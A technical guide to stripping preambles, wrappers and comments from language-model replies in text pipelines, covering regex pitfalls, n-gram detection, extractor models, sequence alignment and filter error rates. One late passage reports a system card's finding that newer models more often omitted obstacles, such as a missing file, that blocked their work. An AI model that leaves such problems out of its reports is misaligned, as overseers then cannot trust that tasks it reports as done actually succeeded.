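Small details of a pattern can decide whether it works. The cleaning function in kerb, a Python library, deletes "Here is", "Here's", "Sure, here is" and similar openings, together with a following "the", "a" or "an". It has these effects on four invented lines:

| Line in the reply | After cleaning |
|---|---|
| Here is the corrected text: | corrected text: |
| Sure! Here is the corrected text: | Sure! Here is the corrected text: |
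| Here is an edited version: | n edited version: |
| Here is another storm, he thought. | nother storm, he thought. |

In the first line, the pattern ends at "the", so the rest of the preamble stays. The second line stays because the pattern allows a comma after "Sure" but not an exclamation mark. In the last two lines, the pattern tries "a" before "an" and doesn't check that the word ends there. The function also applies its patterns at the start of every line, so it can damage a line in the middle of a poem or a novel.

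A safer pattern would apply only at the start of the reply and match the whole preamble, including the colon and the line break after it. It would still need tests on texts that it must leave unchanged. *SEPAL* (2026), a study of models that work together on questions, describes such tests for extracting short answers. The tests include explanations that mention "yes" or "no" without giving a final answer.

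During development, one of *SEPAL*'s extraction rules proved too narrow to accept answers such as "A: Yes". The researchers corrected it and ran the new version on every affected reply they had saved, without asking the models again. Each results file records which version of the extractor produced it. A pipeline that keeps the raw replies can correct its mistakes in the same way, but if it stores only the cleaned text, it can't recover what a faulty pattern deleted.

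### Finding phrases that nobody listed

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated training data using an eight-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For one task, the model wrote Reddit-style posts. The researchers instructed it to output only the post and gave "Certainly! Here's a post..." as an example of what to leave out. Some outputs still began with almost those words, so the researchers used pattern matching to strip preambles from the start and comments from the end.

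*LLM-DetectAIve* (2024), a paper on a tool for detecting machine-written text, reports a similar failure. The prompts asked for the rewritten text in double quotation marks and nothing else, but some outputs still contained "Here is the paraphrased text:" or "Sure!". The researchers removed these phrases partly because a detector might learn to rely on them.

Both teams had to know which phrases to look for. Banerjee and colleagues also used a filter that needs no list. It counts how many documents contain each sequence of five words:

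share of documents with sequence g = documents that contain g / all documents

If a sequence occurred in more than 5% of the documents, the filter discarded every document that contained it. It also discarded any document in which a five-word sequence occurred more than twice. The aim was to remove near-duplicates, because the model kept reusing a few templates.

The same count can reveal preambles that nobody thought to list. Suppose 6,000 of a library's 100,000 corrected paragraphs begin "As requested, the passage now reads:". The sequence "as requested the passage now" then occurs in 6% of the paragraphs, far more often than almost any five-word sequence in ordinary prose. A person who reads the most frequent sequences will notice it and can write a pattern to trim the preamble. The near-duplicate filter would instead discard the paragraphs and lose 6,000 usable corrections.

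A 5% threshold would miss a preamble that occurs in 2% of replies. Counting only the first and last few words of each reply makes a lower threshold practical, such as 0.1%, or 100 replies in 100,000. Very short preambles need a separate count of one-word and two-word openings. Otherwise "Sure!" is counted only as part of longer sequences such as "sure the ship left Cadiz", each of which may occur only once.

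Some frequent phrases belong in the output. Banerjee and colleagues print one conversation that their filter kept and one that it discarded, and both begin "I've been thinking a lot about". This opening is stale, but it is not an artifact. Someone should therefore check each frequent phrase before a program deletes it, for example by seeing whether the source texts also contain it.

The cleaning steps in *Human or Synthetic?* together removed roughly half of the generated candidates. This figure doesn't measure how common preambles were, because stripping a preamble keeps the document, while the filters for length and near-duplicates discard it. In the published counts, about 51% of the conversations were removed, compared with 29% of the Reddit-style posts, including a few that the researchers dropped for another reason.

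### Layout cues

Layout often separates an artifact from the wanted text even when its wording is unfamiliar or in another language. Four cues are especially useful:

- A code fence is probably a wrapper if it opens on the first line of the reply and closes on the last. If the task asked for code and the reply has a single fenced passage, any text outside it is probably commentary.
- A horizontal rule, often typed as three hyphens on their own line, may separate the result from a note to the reader. It can also separate scenes in a story, so a filter that deletes everything after the last rule could remove the ending.
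- A label such as "Corrected sentence:" is safe to remove if it stands at the start of the reply and the source has no such label.
- An end-of-reasoning marker shows where the visible answer should begin, so the program can delete the marker and everything before it. If the marker is missing because the reply reached its length limit, the whole reply may be reasoning, and the program should report a missing result.

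*SEPAL* removes the reasoning before it looks for an answer, because the reasoning can contain answers that the model later rejected.

Layout rules also depend on the type of text. Clark and colleagues dropped up to four title, name or date lines from the start of each essay they studied. The same rule would remove the date from a letter.

Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, measured how often code fences and extra text account for failed replies. Six small open-weight models extracted details such as the lens and shutter speed from 37,346 descriptions of photographs and returned them as JSON. Among the replies that failed a strict check, 35–45% had valid JSON inside a code fence, 20–30% had JSON within conversational text, and 10–20% had text after the JSON. The remaining failures were mostly missing fields, extra fields and faulty syntax.

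Rule-based cleaning raised the best model's score from 0.685 to 0.745 on a scale where 1 means that every detail was right and none was missing. The largest gain was for Qwen 7B, from 0.421 to 0.588. Not all of the improvement came from stripping artifacts, because the program also repaired syntax and standardised units. It also filled missing fields with "null", which can hide an omission, because nobody can then tell whether the description mentioned no lens or the model left the field out.

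### Why to parse before extracting

If the output should be in a format such as JSON, the program should first try to parse the whole reply as it stands, because a valid reply can contain text that looks like a wrapper. For example, a field in a JSON object might contain a software manual that includes a fenced command. A parser reads this object correctly. If kerb's cleaning function ran first, it would delete the fence marks inside the manual, and the damaged object would still parse.

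In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) had seven open-weight models extract information from hospital notes in JSON, XML and YAML. The prompts asked the models to put the result in a code fence so that a program could find it. The program first tried to parse the whole reply and looked for a fenced passage only if that failed.

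Neither step worked for 221 of the roughly 9,000 replies. In 218 of them, the model had repeated itself endlessly, for example by listing "Hepatic dysfunction" again and again. The other three had a broken fence. A better search pattern could have recovered a result from very few of these replies, because the rest contained no complete result. In more than 1,000 other replies, the program found the result but could not parse it, often because a blood pressure such as 128/68 lacked the quotation marks that JSON requires.

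It makes sense to look for repetition before trying to improve the extraction pattern. Banerjee and colleagues discarded a document if any five-word sequence occurred more than twice. That rule would catch a loop like this one, but it would also discard a song with a refrain, so a text pipeline might need a higher limit.

Replies that end too early cause a similar problem. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a test of models' environmental decisions, short length limits left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable choice. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and used a second call, restricted by a schema, to extract the choice. This gave usable answers 96–100% of the time for every affected model. Since they changed both the limit and the extraction method, it is unclear how much the second call contributed.

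A program can't use a parser to check plain text before stripping artifacts, because any string of characters is valid plain text. The closest substitute is to leave a reply unchanged unless it contains a specific cue. This also limits the damage from a bad pattern to the replies it matches.

### Rules or a second model?

A pipeline can also send the reply to a second model with instructions to return only the wanted text. This model may recognise "I have reworded the passage for you:" or "Voici le texte corrigé :" even if neither phrase is on a list. Most published tests of such extractors use short answers, which are easier to copy correctly than whole paragraphs.

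In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to find the final answer in a reply. They compared these models with the search patterns in three widely used testing programs, first on replies to prompts that asked for a fixed answer format and then on replies to new tasks whose prompts set no such format. The table gives the percentage of answers each method extracted correctly.

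| Method | Fixed format requested | New tasks, no fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass (patterns) | 79.4 | 74.4 |
| LM Eval Harness (patterns) | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| UltraEval (patterns) | 57.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4, without special training | not given | 69.6 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9 | 93.4 |

The trained extractor lost much less accuracy than the patterns when the replies became more varied. It also did far better than GPT-4, so a large general model is not necessarily the best extractor. The comparison slightly favours OpenCompass, whose patterns handled only two of the four kinds of answer.

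Extracting answers from 800 replies cost $5.06 with GPT-4 and about $0.02 with the small model. The small model took about 11 seconds to process 200 replies on one powerful graphics card, so 100,000 would take about an hour and a half. Search patterns are faster still and need no graphics card. An extractor would take longer to return a corrected paragraph than a short answer, because it has to write every word again.

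Models that haven't been trained to extract answers vary widely in how well they do it. In *You May Speak Freely* (2025), three models found the species name in 97.9%, 93.3% and 79.0% of replies about photographs, counting only replies in which the answer clearly matched a name on the list. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured accuracy on arithmetic problems was 43.7% when a single strict pattern extracted its answers and 75.5% when a second model did. One strict pattern can perform poorly, but trying several in order would probably have narrowed the gap.

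*LogicSkills* (2026) estimates that its extractor was 98–99% accurate. GPT-4o checked the extractions and flagged five, and a person reviewed those five and ten others chosen at random. The one clear error occurred when a model revised its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change. Ten unflagged cases are too few to show that GPT-4o caught nearly every error, because even if all ten were correct, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate among unflagged extractions would be about a quarter.

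The extractor is usually a chat model too, so it can add its own preamble or edit the text. In Qian and Scherrer's test, Aya Expanse often reworded clean translations. Checking the format won't reveal such changes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SLOT*, trained a model to turn free text into JSON. Its output matched the schema in 99.5% of cases, but its content was only 94.0% similar in meaning to the reference answers. On one set of texts, a Qwen model without this training but with constrained decoding matched the schema every time, yet its content similarity was only 53.5%.

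The second model can also judge candidates without writing any text, so it can't introduce new wording. Kotte trained a small classifier to estimate whether each extracted camera detail was correct. A program then kept the detail, replaced it with another model's answer or left the field empty. This raised the score from 0.745 to 0.890, but the gain depended on having several models' answers to choose from, and Kotte tested only English.

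### Letting the extractor only delete

A second model can also clean a text without rewriting it if it returns only editing commands. Suppose the program numbers the lines of a reply:

```
1: Here is the corrected text:
2: The ship left Cadiz at dawn.
3: I fixed one spelling mistake.
```

The second model outputs `remove_lines(1, 1)` and `remove_lines(3, 3)`, and the program deletes those lines. Line 2 stays exactly as the first model wrote it. If the second model adds "Here are the lines to remove:", the program can reject those words because they are not a valid command. The commands are also much shorter than the text, so they cost less to generate.

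Researchers developed this method to clean web pages for training data. *Programming Every Example* (2024) had small models name lines to remove and strings to replace. *RefineX* (2025) allowed only deletions, so the model couldn't introduce new wording. *UltraX* (2026) allowed models to replace text and add lines, but its cleaning instructions forbade rewriting a sentence to repair its grammar. If deleting a fragment would make a sentence ungrammatical, the model had to keep or delete the whole sentence. These studies dealt with clutter on web pages, so they don't show how reliably such models would find preambles.

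A simpler safeguard, which works with any extractor, is to ask for the wanted text and accept the result only if it appears, character for character, in the first model's reply. This check catches rewording and any preamble the extractor adds, but it misses cases where the extractor copies the original preamble along with the text or leaves out the last paragraph.

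## How can the source text show which part of the output to keep?

A corrected paragraph contains nearly the same characters as the paragraph the program sent, but a preamble such as "Here is the corrected text:" does not appear in the original. A program can therefore find the wanted text by matching the reply with its source, without a list of phrases to remove. Kanerva and colleagues did this with their eighteenth-century books, keeping only the part of each reply between the first and last characters that matched the scanned text. This removes preambles in any wording or language, as well as invented continuations, because the source contains neither.

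### Local sequence alignment, step by step

Sequence alignment pairs the characters of two strings in order and may skip characters in either one. Pairs of equal characters raise the score, while unequal pairs and skipped characters lower it. Local alignment searches for the two stretches, one from each string, whose alignment has the highest score.

The program fills in a table with a row for each source character and a column for each reply character. The cell H(i, j) holds the best score of any match that ends at source character aᵢ and reply character bⱼ:

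H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

Here s is the score for pairing the two characters and g is the penalty for skipping one. The program pairs the characters, skips the one in the source or skips the one in the reply, whichever gives the highest total. If all three totals are negative, it enters 0, so a new match can begin at the next character.

Suppose the source is the damaged word "shp" and the reply is "A: ship ok". The program ignores spaces. It adds 2 points for each pair of matching characters and subtracts 1 for each mismatched pair or skipped character.

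| | A | : | s | h | i | p | o | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **h** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **p** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The highest score, 5, is in the cell where the two p's meet. The program traces back from there through the cells that produced this score. It pairs p with p, skips the i that the model inserted, and pairs h with h and s with s. The matching part of the reply runs from s to p, so the program keeps "ship" and deletes "A:" and "ok".

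Kanerva and colleagues set a penalty of 1 point for the first skipped character in a gap and 0.5 for each further one. Ten skipped characters in a row therefore add 5.5 penalty points, while ten separate one-character gaps add 10, so the scoring favors one long gap over many short ones. The program ignored spaces and hyphens because models often change line breaks and rejoin divided words.

Global alignment aligns the whole of both strings, so every character of a preamble lowers the score, even if the correction is perfect. It suits tasks where the two strings should match completely. Kanerva and colleagues used it to check that scanned pages and human transcriptions contained the same text, and dropped a page if fewer than 10% of the characters matched in any 100-character window. *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (2026) uses global alignment when a model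 repairs text damaged in transmission. Each repaired character has to return to its original position in the signal, but the model often outputs the wrong number of characters despite the prompt. Without alignment, one extra character would shift every later repair.

### How much removal improved the scores

Suppose a 300-character segment has 21 errors, which is a CER of 0.07. A model repairs 15 of them but adds a 27-character preamble and a 150-character list of changes. Each added character counts as an insertion, so the CER rises to

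(6 + 27 + 150) / 300 = 0.61

Once the program cuts the additions, only the six remaining errors count, and the CER is 0.02. If the additions stay in, a good correction scores almost nine times worse than the uncorrected text.

Kanerva and colleagues reported the relative improvement:

(CER before − CER after) / CER before × 100%

In this example, the score is −771% with the additions and 71% without them. One such reply would cancel out more than ten good corrections in an average, so the researchers set any segment score below −100% to −100%.

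The models were tested on 200 segments of about 200 words, each with an accurate human transcription. The table gives the average improvement in CER before and after alignment removed the extra text.

| Model | Without removal | With removal | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −53.6% | 38.7% | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −74.1% | 7.3% | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −57.4% | 19.5% | 76.9 |
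| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 58.1% | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.3% | 35.6% | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1% | 28.2% | 0.1 |

All three Llama models improved the text, but they appear to have ruined it unless their added explanations are removed. The Llama models added explanations very systematically, GPT-4o did so occasionally, and the Gemma models seldom added anything. Differences in training probably explain this. Size doesn't, since the largest Llama model behaved much like the smallest.

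Segment scores cannot fall below −100%, so the figures without removal understate the damage. This floor also allows a rough estimate of how much text had additions. If every addition lowered its segment's score to −100%, and the other segments scored the same as the cleaned average, additions would have affected about two-thirds of Llama-3.1-70B's text and 3% of GPT-4o's. The true shares may be higher, because a short preamble on a long segment lowers the score by less than that.

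All of these models date from 2024, so the table is mainly of historical interest. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, tested newer models on 94 snippets from Swiss newspapers, scanned with five OCR programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the CER by an average of 44.5%, Qwen3.7 Max by 43.5% and GPT-5.2 by 39.5%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o.

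Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, raised the character error rate by 2.4% on average, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute to added text. This is plausible even though the model reduced the word error rate by 35.7%. A comment adds about the same amount to both rates, but the word error rate started much higher, so corrections had more room to outweigh the additions. The researchers give no scores with the additions removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, the still smaller Qwen3-8B sometimes returned explanations even though the prompt demanded "only the corrected text".

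Some newer evaluations use a measure that additions distort less. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) ranked systems by the character match error rate (cMER), which divides the number of errors by the number of errors plus correct characters. It can't exceed 1, so it needs no floor. In the example above, if the six remaining errors are wrong letters, the reply with its additions has a cMER of 183/477, or 0.38, instead of a CER of 0.61, although the additions are still in the text and would annoy a reader just as much.

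### Where alignment fails

The most serious failure occurs when a reply repeats the source before correcting it:

```
Original: The ship lef Cadiz at dawn.
Corrected: The ship left Cadiz at dawn.
```

When a reply contains both an uncorrected copy of the source and a corrected version, local alignment selects the copy because it matches the source perfectly, and the program discards the correction. A safer rule is to set the reply aside if a second stretch matches the source almost as well. Rejecting every exact copy would not help, because an exact copy is the right result when the source has no errors.

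Lists of changes also quote the source, but they usually do less harm because the program can pair each source character only once. If it paired a misspelt word from the middle of the passage with its quotation in the list, it would lose the matches for everything after that word.

The risk is greater at the end of the passage. With the gap penalties that Kanerva and colleagues used, skipping 30 characters to reach a quotation subtracts 15.5 points. If each matching pair of characters adds 1 point, the program would choose the quotation only if it scored over 15.5 points more than the correction when matched against the source's ending. One misspelt last word can't make that much difference, but a badly garbled last line might, and the program would then keep part of the list.

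Damage at the edges of the source text can also make the program cut too much. One of the worst scans in the study by Kanerva and colleagues begins "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig." If a model corrects the first word to "Woke", the first matching character is the k, so a strict cut would leave "ke up at Six". Moving each cut outward to the nearest space would restore the word and keep any full stop the model added at the end.

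Correction also tends to be weakest at the beginning of a segment. When Kanerva and colleagues divided pages into segments, Llama-3.1-70B reduced errors by 29.1% in the last ten words before a boundary, but by only 9.8% in the first ten words after it, where it had no earlier text as context. Including the previous segment in the prompt raised the reduction after the boundary to more than 21%. If the model then repeats the previous segment in its reply, aligning the reply with only the current segment should remove the repetition.

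A word that the model restores at the start or end of the text is harder to keep. If the scanner missed the first word of "The ship left Cadiz at dawn" and the model put it back, the program would delete "The" along with any preamble. This may be acceptable for old books, where a model that can't see the page is only guessing. The competition run by Ehrmann and colleagues forbade systems to add content that the source lacked. In grammar correction, though, the user may want a missing first word restored.

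Because the method trims only the ends of a reply, it also leaves inserted notes in place.

If very little of the output matches the source text, the program shouldn't store just the matching part, because the reply may be a refusal, a very heavy correction or a remark such as "No correction needed". In a correction task, the program can keep the source text instead, which is the right result for that remark and harmless in the other cases.

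A translation usually shares too little text with its source for character matching to work reliably. "The ship left Cadiz at dawn" and "Le navire quitta Cadix à l'aube" share little apart from "Cadi". An English preamble may resemble the English source more than the French translation does, so the program could keep part of the preamble and delete the translation. A summary may copy some phrases, but it leaves out, reorders and rewords much of the source, so the first and last matches don't reliably mark where the summary starts and ends. Tags are a better choice for both tasks.

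### Limits on length

A much simpler check compares only the lengths of the source and the reply. Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models*, applied a limit of 1.5 times the source's length when they tested 14 models on historical texts. In the main text they describe discarding anything longer than the limit, but in the appendix they describe trimming the reply to that length.

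Suppose a model returns the heading "CHAPTER TWO" after the usual preamble. The heading has 11 characters, so trimming the output to 1.5 times that length leaves 16 characters, and the program stores "Here is the corr". Trimming removes text only from the end, so it keeps the preamble and can delete the wanted text.

Zakaria-ENSIAS, a team in the 2026 competition, used a looser rule and never trimmed replies. Its program accepted replies between 0.35 and 2.8 times the source's length. If a reply fell outside that range, the program repeated the request up to twice, then used the source text if no reply qualified. The lower limit catches replies that leave out most of the text.

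Here is how each rule would handle the earlier example, in which a 300-character source led to a 477-character reply:

| Filter | What the program stores | CER |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole reply | 0.61 |
| Trim to 1.5 times the source | The preamble, the correction and most of the list | 0.52 |
| Discard above 1.5 times and use the source | The uncorrected source | 0.07 |
| Accept from 0.35 to 2.8 times | The whole reply | 0.61 |
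| Local alignment | The correction | 0.02 |

Small additions pass all these length limits. Boros and colleagues print a reply in which the model BLOOMZ corrected a sentence of about 145 characters and added "Thank you for your assistance", which made the result only about 1.2 times as long as the source. Their other cleaning rules removed spaces, quotation marks, repeated parts of the prompt and some set phrases. Cleaning improved every model's scores, but most models still made the texts worse because filtering cannot repair bad corrections.

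The competition's winning team, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, measured how much the text had changed instead of how long it was. If the CER between the reply and the source exceeded 15%, the program sent the document to a larger model. A 27-character preamble and 15 repairs on a 300-character segment add up to only 14%, so that reply would pass. A perfect correction of a badly damaged page could exceed the limit without containing any artifact. The check helps to choose which replies to examine, but it doesn't show what to delete.

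### Checking each edit

A program can also compare the output with the source text and decide separately about each difference. In *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026), a model first rewrites a whole passage of scanned text. The program aligns the rewrite with the scanned text and divides the differences into blocks, each of which replaces, inserts or deletes a run of characters. A second model with only 0.6 billion parameters, called the gate, then estimates whether each block is helpful. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program restores the scanned text at that point.

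Fonseca Cacho trained the gate on about 160,000 blocks from rewrites by two Qwen3 models. To label each block, the program applied only that block's change to the scanned text and checked whether the cMER fell or rose. The gate's input is the block, the proposed replacement and 60 characters of context on each side. One version also uses the rewriting model's token probabilities, but a version without them worked almost as well, so the method can handle models that return only text.

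The gate improved the results of all five rewriting models in the first test on the competition's data. With Qwen2.5-72B, the average cMER fell from 0.0149 to 0.0106, compared with 0.0226 for the uncorrected scans. The benefit was especially clear on German book pages that already had almost no errors. Qwen3-32B had made nearly all of them worse, raising the cMER from 0.0040 to 0.0119, and the gate brought it down to 0.0034.

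The gate also lowered the cMER of Zakaria-ENSIAS's published results from 0.0209 to 0.0121, although that team had already applied its length limits. But it raised the cMER of the winning run from 0.0050 to 0.0065. Fonseca Cacho had set the threshold using less accurate models, and when most of a system's edits are right, most of the edits the gate rejects are right too. The gate also made the output of four of the five rewriting models worse on a set of French newspapers.

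In principle, this method could remove an inserted note from the middle of a reply. A preamble would appear as an insertion before the first word. However, the alignment gives one long insertion the same penalty as several short ones with the same total length, so it may match stray letters in the preamble to the source and split the preamble into several blocks. If the gate then accepted one of these blocks, a fragment of the preamble would remain.

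Fonseca Cacho's results combine all kinds of edits, so they don't show how often the gate catches preambles. The gate is probably a poor filter for wrappers such as quotation marks or a bare code fence. Adding these doesn't change the competition score, which ignores punctuation, and Fonseca Cacho left edits that didn't change the score out of the training data.

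## How can one tell whether a filter removes too much?

A preamble that a filter missed is still there for a reader to notice, but a sentence that it deleted by mistake leaves no trace in the stored text. To measure both kinds of error, someone has to read a set of replies, mark the wanted text in each one and compare it with what the filter kept. Three figures describe the result:

- recall = replies with artifacts that the filter fixed / all replies with artifacts
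- precision = replies that the filter fixed / all replies that it changed
- false-removal rate = clean replies that the filter damaged / all clean replies

A clean reply has no artifacts. A filter fixes a reply if it removes every artifact and keeps all the wanted text, so a filter that removes the first sentence of the wanted text along with the preamble hasn't fixed the reply.

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them with artifacts. The filter fixes 480 of these, misses the other 20 and damages 38 of the 9,500 clean outputs (0.4%). The developer then keeps the same filter but switches to a better model, which leaves artifacts in only 20 outputs.

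| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with artifacts | 500 | 20 |
| Outputs fixed | 480 | 19 |
| Clean outputs damaged | 38 | 40 |
| Recall | 96% | 95% |
| False-removal rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 93% | 32% |
| Faulty outputs without the filter | 500 | 20 |
| Faulty outputs with the filter | 58 | 41 |

The filter cut the number of faulty outputs from the old model from 500 to 58, but it doubles the number from the new one. Its recall and false-removal rate have hardly changed, but nearly all of the new model's outputs are clean before filtering, so most of the changes the filter makes are mistakes.

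If p is the share of outputs with artifacts, r the recall and f the false-removal rate, the filter reduces the number of faulty outputs only when r × p is greater than f × (1 − p), or

p > f / (r + f)

For this filter, the threshold is 0.004 / 0.964, or about 0.41%. Below that rate, the pipeline does better without it.

The formula gives equal weight to a leftover preamble and a lost sentence, but a reader can skip the preamble and can't restore the sentence. If the developer considers a damaged output ten times as bad as a leftover artifact, f is multiplied by ten and the threshold rises to 4%. Even the old model, at 5%, was only just above that.

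A filter's recall and false-removal rate can change with the model, the prompt or the kind of text, so developers should test the filter again whenever they change any of these.

### A parser checked by hand

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, report a hand check of this kind. They gave 53 models simple problems, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers, and told them to put the final answer in a box. Their parser looked first for a box, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a result in a code block. If these failed, it took a number from the last lines. The researchers checked a stratified sample of 500 responses, with some drawn from each task and model family.

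| Rule | Share of responses handled | Success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |
| All rules together | 100% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

The combined rules succeed more often than any single rule, perhaps because a response that one rule can't parse is passed to the next. "Success" here means that the extracted answer matched the true one. This measure mixes the parser's errors with the model's, since it counts a correctly extracted wrong answer as a failure. To test a filter on corrected text, one should compare its output with what the model wrote, not with a perfect correction.

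The last-lines rule handled few responses but, based on the table's figures, produced about a third of the false positives. Its false-positive rate is very uncertain because the rule handled only 21 of the 500 responses (4.2%) and got about two of those wrong (8.7%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

Srivastava and colleagues divide the failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker (31%) and endless repetition or similar breakdowns (22%). If these shares come from the sample of 500 responses, they are too precise, since 1.3% of 500 is six or seven responses. The study also gives the 98.7% figure both for an analysis of more than 5,000 responses and for all 2.1 million, so it is unclear which set the figure describes.

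One published rule suits only some test data. The parser rejects a median that appears in the original list, to avoid mistaking a number from the question for the answer. The lists in the study had 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, so the median was the average of the two middle ones and was rarely in the list. In a list of seven numbers, the median is always one of the seven, so the rule would reject every correct answer.

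The researchers considered unreadable responses faults of the models, so they left them out of their accuracy figures. This can overstate the accuracy of a model that often breaks down. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and repeats itself endlessly on the other 10, its accuracy is 80% of all questions but 89% of the readable ones. A report on a pipeline should give the number of unreadable responses next to the score.

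Srivastava and colleagues kept revising the parser as they added models. They read the outputs it had misread, added patterns and checks, and tested the new version on a collection of difficult cases. These cases show whether a repair worked, but a new pattern can also damage replies that the old version handled correctly, so the test should include many ordinary replies too.

### How to find rare errors

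Random sampling is a slow way to find false removals. In the example with the old model, 38 of 10,000 outputs were damaged. A random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one damaged output on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none.

A filter can only damage outputs it changes, so someone checking for false removals can ignore the rest. The filter changed 518 outputs, and a random sample of 200 of those would include about 15 damaged ones. The filter changed only 59 of the new model's outputs, so the checker can read them all.

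Sampling by rule helps in the same way. If Srivastava and colleagues had checked 125 responses from each of their four rules, they would still have read 500, but 125 would have come from the last-lines rule instead of 21. To estimate the total number of errors from such a sample, the developer multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size and adds the results:

estimated errors = N₁ × e₁/n₁ + N₂ × e₂/n₂ + …

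where N is the number of outputs in a group, n the number checked and e the number of errors found. Simply averaging all 500 results would give the rare rule far too much weight.

Missed artifacts are harder to find because they are among the outputs that the filter left alone, and in the example only 20 of those 9,482 outputs have artifacts. The developer can first separate the suspicious ones, such as replies much longer than their source or replies with a short first line that ends in a colon. Suppose the developer reads all 300 of these and finds 18 artifacts, then reads a random 500 of the other 9,182 and finds none. At 95% confidence, those 9,182 outputs could still contain up to about 55 artifacts, so recall may be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

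Testing for false removals takes less work with text that is known to be clean. A library can run its filter on 100,000 paragraphs written by people, where every deletion is a mistake. If the false-removal rate is 0.4%, the test produces about 400 examples without anyone having to search for them. Testing a filter that compares the reply with its source requires pairs of texts, such as scanned pages and accurate human transcriptions. The developer can pass in each transcription as if a model had written it and check whether the filter cuts anything, such as a first word that the scanner had missed.

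This test covers only the kinds of text in the collection. Model output can also differ from human writing in ways that trigger a pattern, so the developer still has to read some real replies. After repairing a rule, it is best to draw a new sample, because the repaired rule will do well on the errors that prompted the repair.

### Additions that carry information

Which removals count as false depends on what the developer wants to keep. A filter that deletes "I couldn't read the last line" removes an artifact that doesn't belong in the book, but it also removes the only warning that a line is missing. The table gives invented examples from a correction task.

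| Addition | What the library needs to know |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry, I can't help with this text. | The paragraph has no correction. |
| The passage breaks off in the middle of a sentence. | The program may have split the page in the wrong place. |
| [two words illegible] | Someone should look at the original page. |
| I read "Sx" as "Six", but it could be "Sex", short for Sussex. | The correction is a guess. |

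The library loses little if a filter removes "I fixed two spelling mistakes", since a program can find the changes by comparing the two texts. But the additions in the table contain information that is in neither the source nor the corrected text.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) describes a collection in which such additions affect what the texts mean. Twelve models wrote animal fables under three set-ups. One used the original system prompt of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known in early 2023 for a persona called Sydney. The collection should have contained 4,536 fables, but some files contain refusals instead. Under the Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25.

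GPT-4o refused one request with "I'm sorry, but I cannot create a story with that specific request" and offered a more general tale about a whale and a shark. Anyone measuring the average length of the fables, or counting the animals in them, would have to exclude this reply first. But the refusals are also informative, because they show that requests for a fable about the model's own "situation" caused trouble in all the models under the Bing prompt.

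Claude 4.5 Sonnet responded differently to the same prompt. It said that it was Claude, not Sydney, and then wrote the fable anyway. A filter that deletes introductions would remove this statement and leave a complete story that looks like Sydney's work. A researcher comparing personas would then not know that the model had rejected the role.

### How a failed task can disappear

Suppose the bottom of a scanned page is cut off and the model replies:

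```
Here is the corrected text:
The ship left Cadiz at dawn. By noon the wind had
The rest of the page is missing, so I stopped here.
```

A filter that compares the reply with its source will remove the first and last lines. This scores perfectly on the measures above, because the filter removes every artifact and keeps all the wanted text. The library then records the correction as successful, and nobody learns that the page needs a new scan.

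A prompt that says "Return only the corrected text, without comments" can hide the problem more thoroughly than a filter can. The model may return the unfinished sentence without explanation or invent an ending. If the library kept the raw reply, it can recover a warning that a filter deleted, but not one that the prompt kept the model from writing.

Fallback rules can have the same effect. If a program stores the source text whenever the model refuses, the book stays complete, but a paragraph the model refused to correct looks the same as one that needed no correction.

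Models can also leave out problems for other reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. According to the system card, a report on the models' safety tests, the new models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (summarised in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

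OpenAI tested what the models reported about their own work, and the finding is no evidence that filters or requests for bare output caused the omissions. But even with a recent model, a developer can't assume that a task succeeded because the model reported no problems. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so it is worth explicitly asking the model to report obstacles.

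### A field for notes and a status code

A pipeline can ask for problems without letting them into the text by giving them their own fields:

```
{"status": "partial",
 "text": "The ship left Cadiz at dawn. By noon the wind had",
 "notes": "The rest of the page is missing."}
```
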